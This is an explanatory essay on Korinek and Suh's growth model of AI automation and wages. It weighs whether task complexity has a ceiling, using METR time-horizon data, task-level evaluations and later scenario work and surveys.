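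A rough extension of the model shows how much rising wages could speed up automation. Suppose firms automate a task as soon as the compute for it costs less than a worker, and the price of compute halves every two years. The automation index then grows at about 35 percent a year plus the growth rate of wages. In the business-as-usual case, 2 percent wage growth raises λg only from 1 percent to about 1.06 percent. The feedback is much stronger at the wage-maximizing pace, where it cuts long-run wage growth from 18 percent to about 12 percent. If complexity has no maximum, some tasks would still be too complex to automate profitably at any given time, so high wages alone would not lead to full automation. They could do so if complexity has a maximum, even after machines stopped improving.

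## Can a forecaster tell which case holds, and how has the model been used?

The main argument that task complexity has a maximum is that the human brain has finite computing capacity, for which Korinek and Suh cite a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, a December 2023 article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Korinek extends the argument to emotions, creativity and intuition, which on this view are also the outputs of neural circuits and biochemical reactions.

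A rough calculation suggests how high such a ceiling might be. Restrepo's upper figure for the brains of all living people is 10²⁸ operations per second, or about 10¹⁸ per person. Over a career of 80,000 hours that is roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so no task that one person can finish takes a brain more than that. But the model measures complexity by the computation a machine needs, and a machine that works differently from a brain might need far more. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, points out that neural networks can in theory perform any information-processing task, given enough resources and training data, which makes a ceiling plausible but doesn't show how high it is.

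The assumption that work divides into atomistic tasks also favors a ceiling on task complexity. If all work breaks down into basic functions of individual brains, a project that occupies a large team for decades adds many tasks but no especially complex ones. This is hard to reconcile with the unbounded case taken literally, which makes more sense as an approximation to a ceiling that machines won't reach for a very long time, or as a description of work that societies refuse to automate.

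The evidence against a ceiling on task complexity is mostly historical. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have moved into more complex work as machines took over simpler work. Korinek and colleagues report Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. Marginal tasks can also grow into whole occupations. Nottingham quotes Trammell's remark that many people now do narrow versions of the work of a "scribe" or "philosopher", which once made up less than 1 percent of tasks.

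These are good reasons to expect new work, but they are weak evidence about whether task complexity has a ceiling. People would have moved into more complex work in the bounded case too, as long as machines were far from the maximum. New occupations may also be automated. Language models now do well at much of the work of the scribe's successors, such as drafting and summarizing.

### Why past automation reveals little about the tail

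A forecaster can't use data on automated tasks to tell which case holds either, because the two cases can look almost the same for years. The table compares Korinek and Suh's 20-year timeline to AGI with an unbounded economy in which λg is 5 percent. Both start from the paper's automated share of 60.8 percent.

| Years from start | Tasks left to people, with a ceiling | Tasks left to people, without a ceiling |
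|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| 1 | 37.2% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| 15 | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 14.4% |

After five years, the automated share differs by only about one percentage point between the two paths, but wages collapse on the first and eventually grow by 10 percent a year on the second. A forecaster would have to measure that share very precisely to tell the paths apart in time, and even a perfect measurement would not rule out a ceiling on task complexity further up.

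### What tests of AI systems measure

The best-known measure of task difficulty comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The best models at the time had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's post about METR's 2026 update, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

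If task length were a good measure of complexity, these figures would be estimates of g, the growth rate of the automation index. Going from threefold to tenfold growth a year would roughly double both g and λg. But the wage also depends on λ, which describes how many very complex tasks the economy has, and time horizons provide no information about λ.

Time-horizon measurements are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher explains that analysis choices matter more as models solve most of the tasks. Correcting one modeling mistake lowered recent models' horizons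 by up to 20 percent. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, cover much more of the economy. They took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, wrote up to two realistic examples of each, and had 41 language models attempt them. People with experience in the occupation judged whether a manager would accept each result without edits. Across all models, 60 percent of results were acceptable. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

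Mertens and colleagues find that AI's failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years over a wide range of task lengths. If the failure rate matched the share of tasks left to people, λg would be 25 to 32 percent a year. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse above 18 percent even without a ceiling on task complexity, so at this pace a forecaster wouldn't need to know which case holds to predict a collapse.

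There are strong reasons not to read the figure that way. The researchers first used GPT-4 to discard tasks on which a language model would cut the time needed by less than 10 percent, which removes much of the tail that matters for wages. They also call their projected success rate of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 an upper bound, because it assumes recent progress continues. Even a 97 percent success rate would not settle whether task complexity has a ceiling, because in the model the last few percent of tasks can be worth a great deal.

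Measuring the automated share also requires deciding how much each task counts. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, estimate how workers in 876 US occupations divide their time among nearly 18,000 tasks. They took the frequency of each task from O\*NET surveys and had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer each time it is done. They then solved for durations that add up to a seven-hour day. In five occupations, they compared their rankings of tasks by duration with rankings by 10 or 11 workers and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.66.

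Weighting tasks by the time they take changes the estimates considerably. Under an earlier weighting, language models could substantially speed up 44 percent of massage therapists' tasks, but these tasks take up only 16 percent of their time. For actuaries, weighting by time raises the share from 37 to 89 percent. Of the 25 occupations most exposed to AI, 11 drop off the list when tasks are weighted by time.

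Working time is a natural way to weight tasks in Korinek and Suh's model because, as long as labor is scarce, workers spread their time evenly over the tasks that machines can't do. The share of current working time that machines take over in a year is therefore an estimate of λg, and statisticians could in principle track that share.

Use of AI so far suggests a very low λg. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and that workers used it for about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. Even if AI had fully automated all of that work since 2024, λg would have been only about half a percent a year. Tests of what AI can do suggest 25 to 32 percent, so the thresholds of 9 and 18 percent both lie between the two estimates. A wage forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast use catches up with ability. Korinek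 and Suh's model leaves out this lag because it assumes that firms automate every task as soon as machines can do it.

### Do tasks fall in a single order?

The automation index also assumes that machines master tasks in a single order of increasing complexity. Task length does not provide that order. Among METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 for METR's software and research tasks, but by only about 1.08 for the tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied. In roughly half of the job families in that second set, length makes no statistically detectable difference.

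Progress also varies by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares results on nine benchmarks, along with data on Tesla's self-driving software. In early 2025, time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, mathematics and science questions. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since they accounted for 75 percent of failures on one computer-use benchmark. Horizons in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months, while the horizon for self-driving doubled about every 20 months.

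The contrast was even sharper by late 2026. AI had proved famous open theorems, but Decrypt reported that October, in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Most people would think the theorems were much harder than the code changes.

Korinek and Suh can partly answer this, because their ranking of tasks by compute often differs from human intuition. The 88 percent figure is also compatible with machines doing a high share of the tasks. If a code change consists of 20 atomistic tasks, each with an independent 10 percent chance of needing a person, then 88 percent of changes need a person even though machines do 90 percent of the tasks.

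We can always rank tasks by the date on which machines first manage them, so no sequence of events can refute outright the idea that tasks have a single order. Uneven progress is a bigger problem for the model. If some fields advance several times as fast as others, a single growth rate for the index doesn't describe them all, and the slowest field determines when full automation arrives. METR similarly says that the date and speed of automation will likely depend on progress in the last skills that machines master.

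Difficulty may also have more than one dimension. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), how far automation extends depends on the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Computing power lowers the cost of automation, while human cognition and slow feedback limit how far the cost of verification can fall. This would help explain the contrast between theorems and code, since a computer can check a formal proof, but someone has to judge whether a code change does what the company wants. Reliability matters too. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that a time horizon refers to a success rate of 50 percent, which is too low for many uses, so even tasks much shorter than the horizon may remain unautomated.

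### From the IMF article to the Anthropic Institute

Korinek used an early version of the model in the IMF article to urge policymakers to prepare for several futures at once. He considered three scenarios, business as usual and the two AGI timelines, and gave each a probability of more than 10 percent. Those minimums add up to only 30 percent, so they show which scenarios he thought governments should take seriously but not which one he expected. He suggested that governments test their tax systems and safety nets against all three, and watch benchmarks, investment, adoption and economic statistics for signs of which was coming true. In 2024 he added research breakthroughs and financial markets to the list of indicators. These indicators can show how fast automation is moving, but not whether it will reach a tail of tasks that machines can't do.

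One of the scenarios can already be partly tested. In the five-year timeline, counted from the article's publication, machines do about 84 percent of tasks by December 2026, and wages then collapse. Nothing like that has happened, and Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted. Either machines are less capable than the timeline assumes, or firms are slow to use them. The results on ability and use suggest that slow adoption is at least part of the reason.

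*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, discusses how people might lose influence as machines take over their work. According to Nottingham, the 20-year simulation inspired the paper's only chart. If people's influence depends on their share of income, they could lose influence even when task complexity is unbounded. In that case, labor's share also tends to zero once λg reaches 9 percent, even if wages are still rising.

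A writer on Marginal Revolution asked whether the 2024 paper was the best so far on its topics. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls growth models of this kind indispensable, but concludes from them that output after AGI is "radically assumption-sensitive". The size of the fall in wages also depends on the assumed starting values.

The most detailed successor is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek and four coauthors published through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. It keeps the basic structure of the 2024 model and cites the 2024 paper as one of the benchmarks for its most extreme scenario. But its scenarios end in 2030, and in them AI affects only cognitive work. It also adds unemployment, which arises because displaced workers need time to find jobs in other occupations. It doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios.

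Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. The 3,259 people who answered every question provided the inputs for the last column of the table.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey median |
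|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% | +2.6% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |

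In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's work by 2030, including almost half of cognitive work. It does 90 percent of this work without a worker, and no new human tasks appear. By the scenario's parameters, machines take over about 14 percent of the remaining human tasks in 2029, a rate between the two thresholds in the 2024 paper.

The average wage still rises because investors respond strongly to higher returns, making the capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. If capital responded only a third as strongly, the average wage would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher. So here too, even over a few years, whether wages rise or fall depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. The feedback from AI to research, which can produce explosive growth in the 2024 paper, adds less than 1 percent to the stock of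 ideas by 2030.

All three scenarios in the new paper assume that AI will eventually be able to do all cognitive work, and differ in how much of it AI can do by 2030, so the paper does not test for a ceiling. The survey comes closer to the question, because respondents could answer that AI would never match professionals at a task. Forty percent gave that answer for a Nobel-level scientific discovery, but 19 percent also gave it for routine business emails and documents, which makes the answers hard to take as informed judgments about the limits of machines. Korinek and colleagues also decided to count AI doing all eight tasks as 95 percent of knowledge work. The survey therefore contains no information about the last 5 percent.
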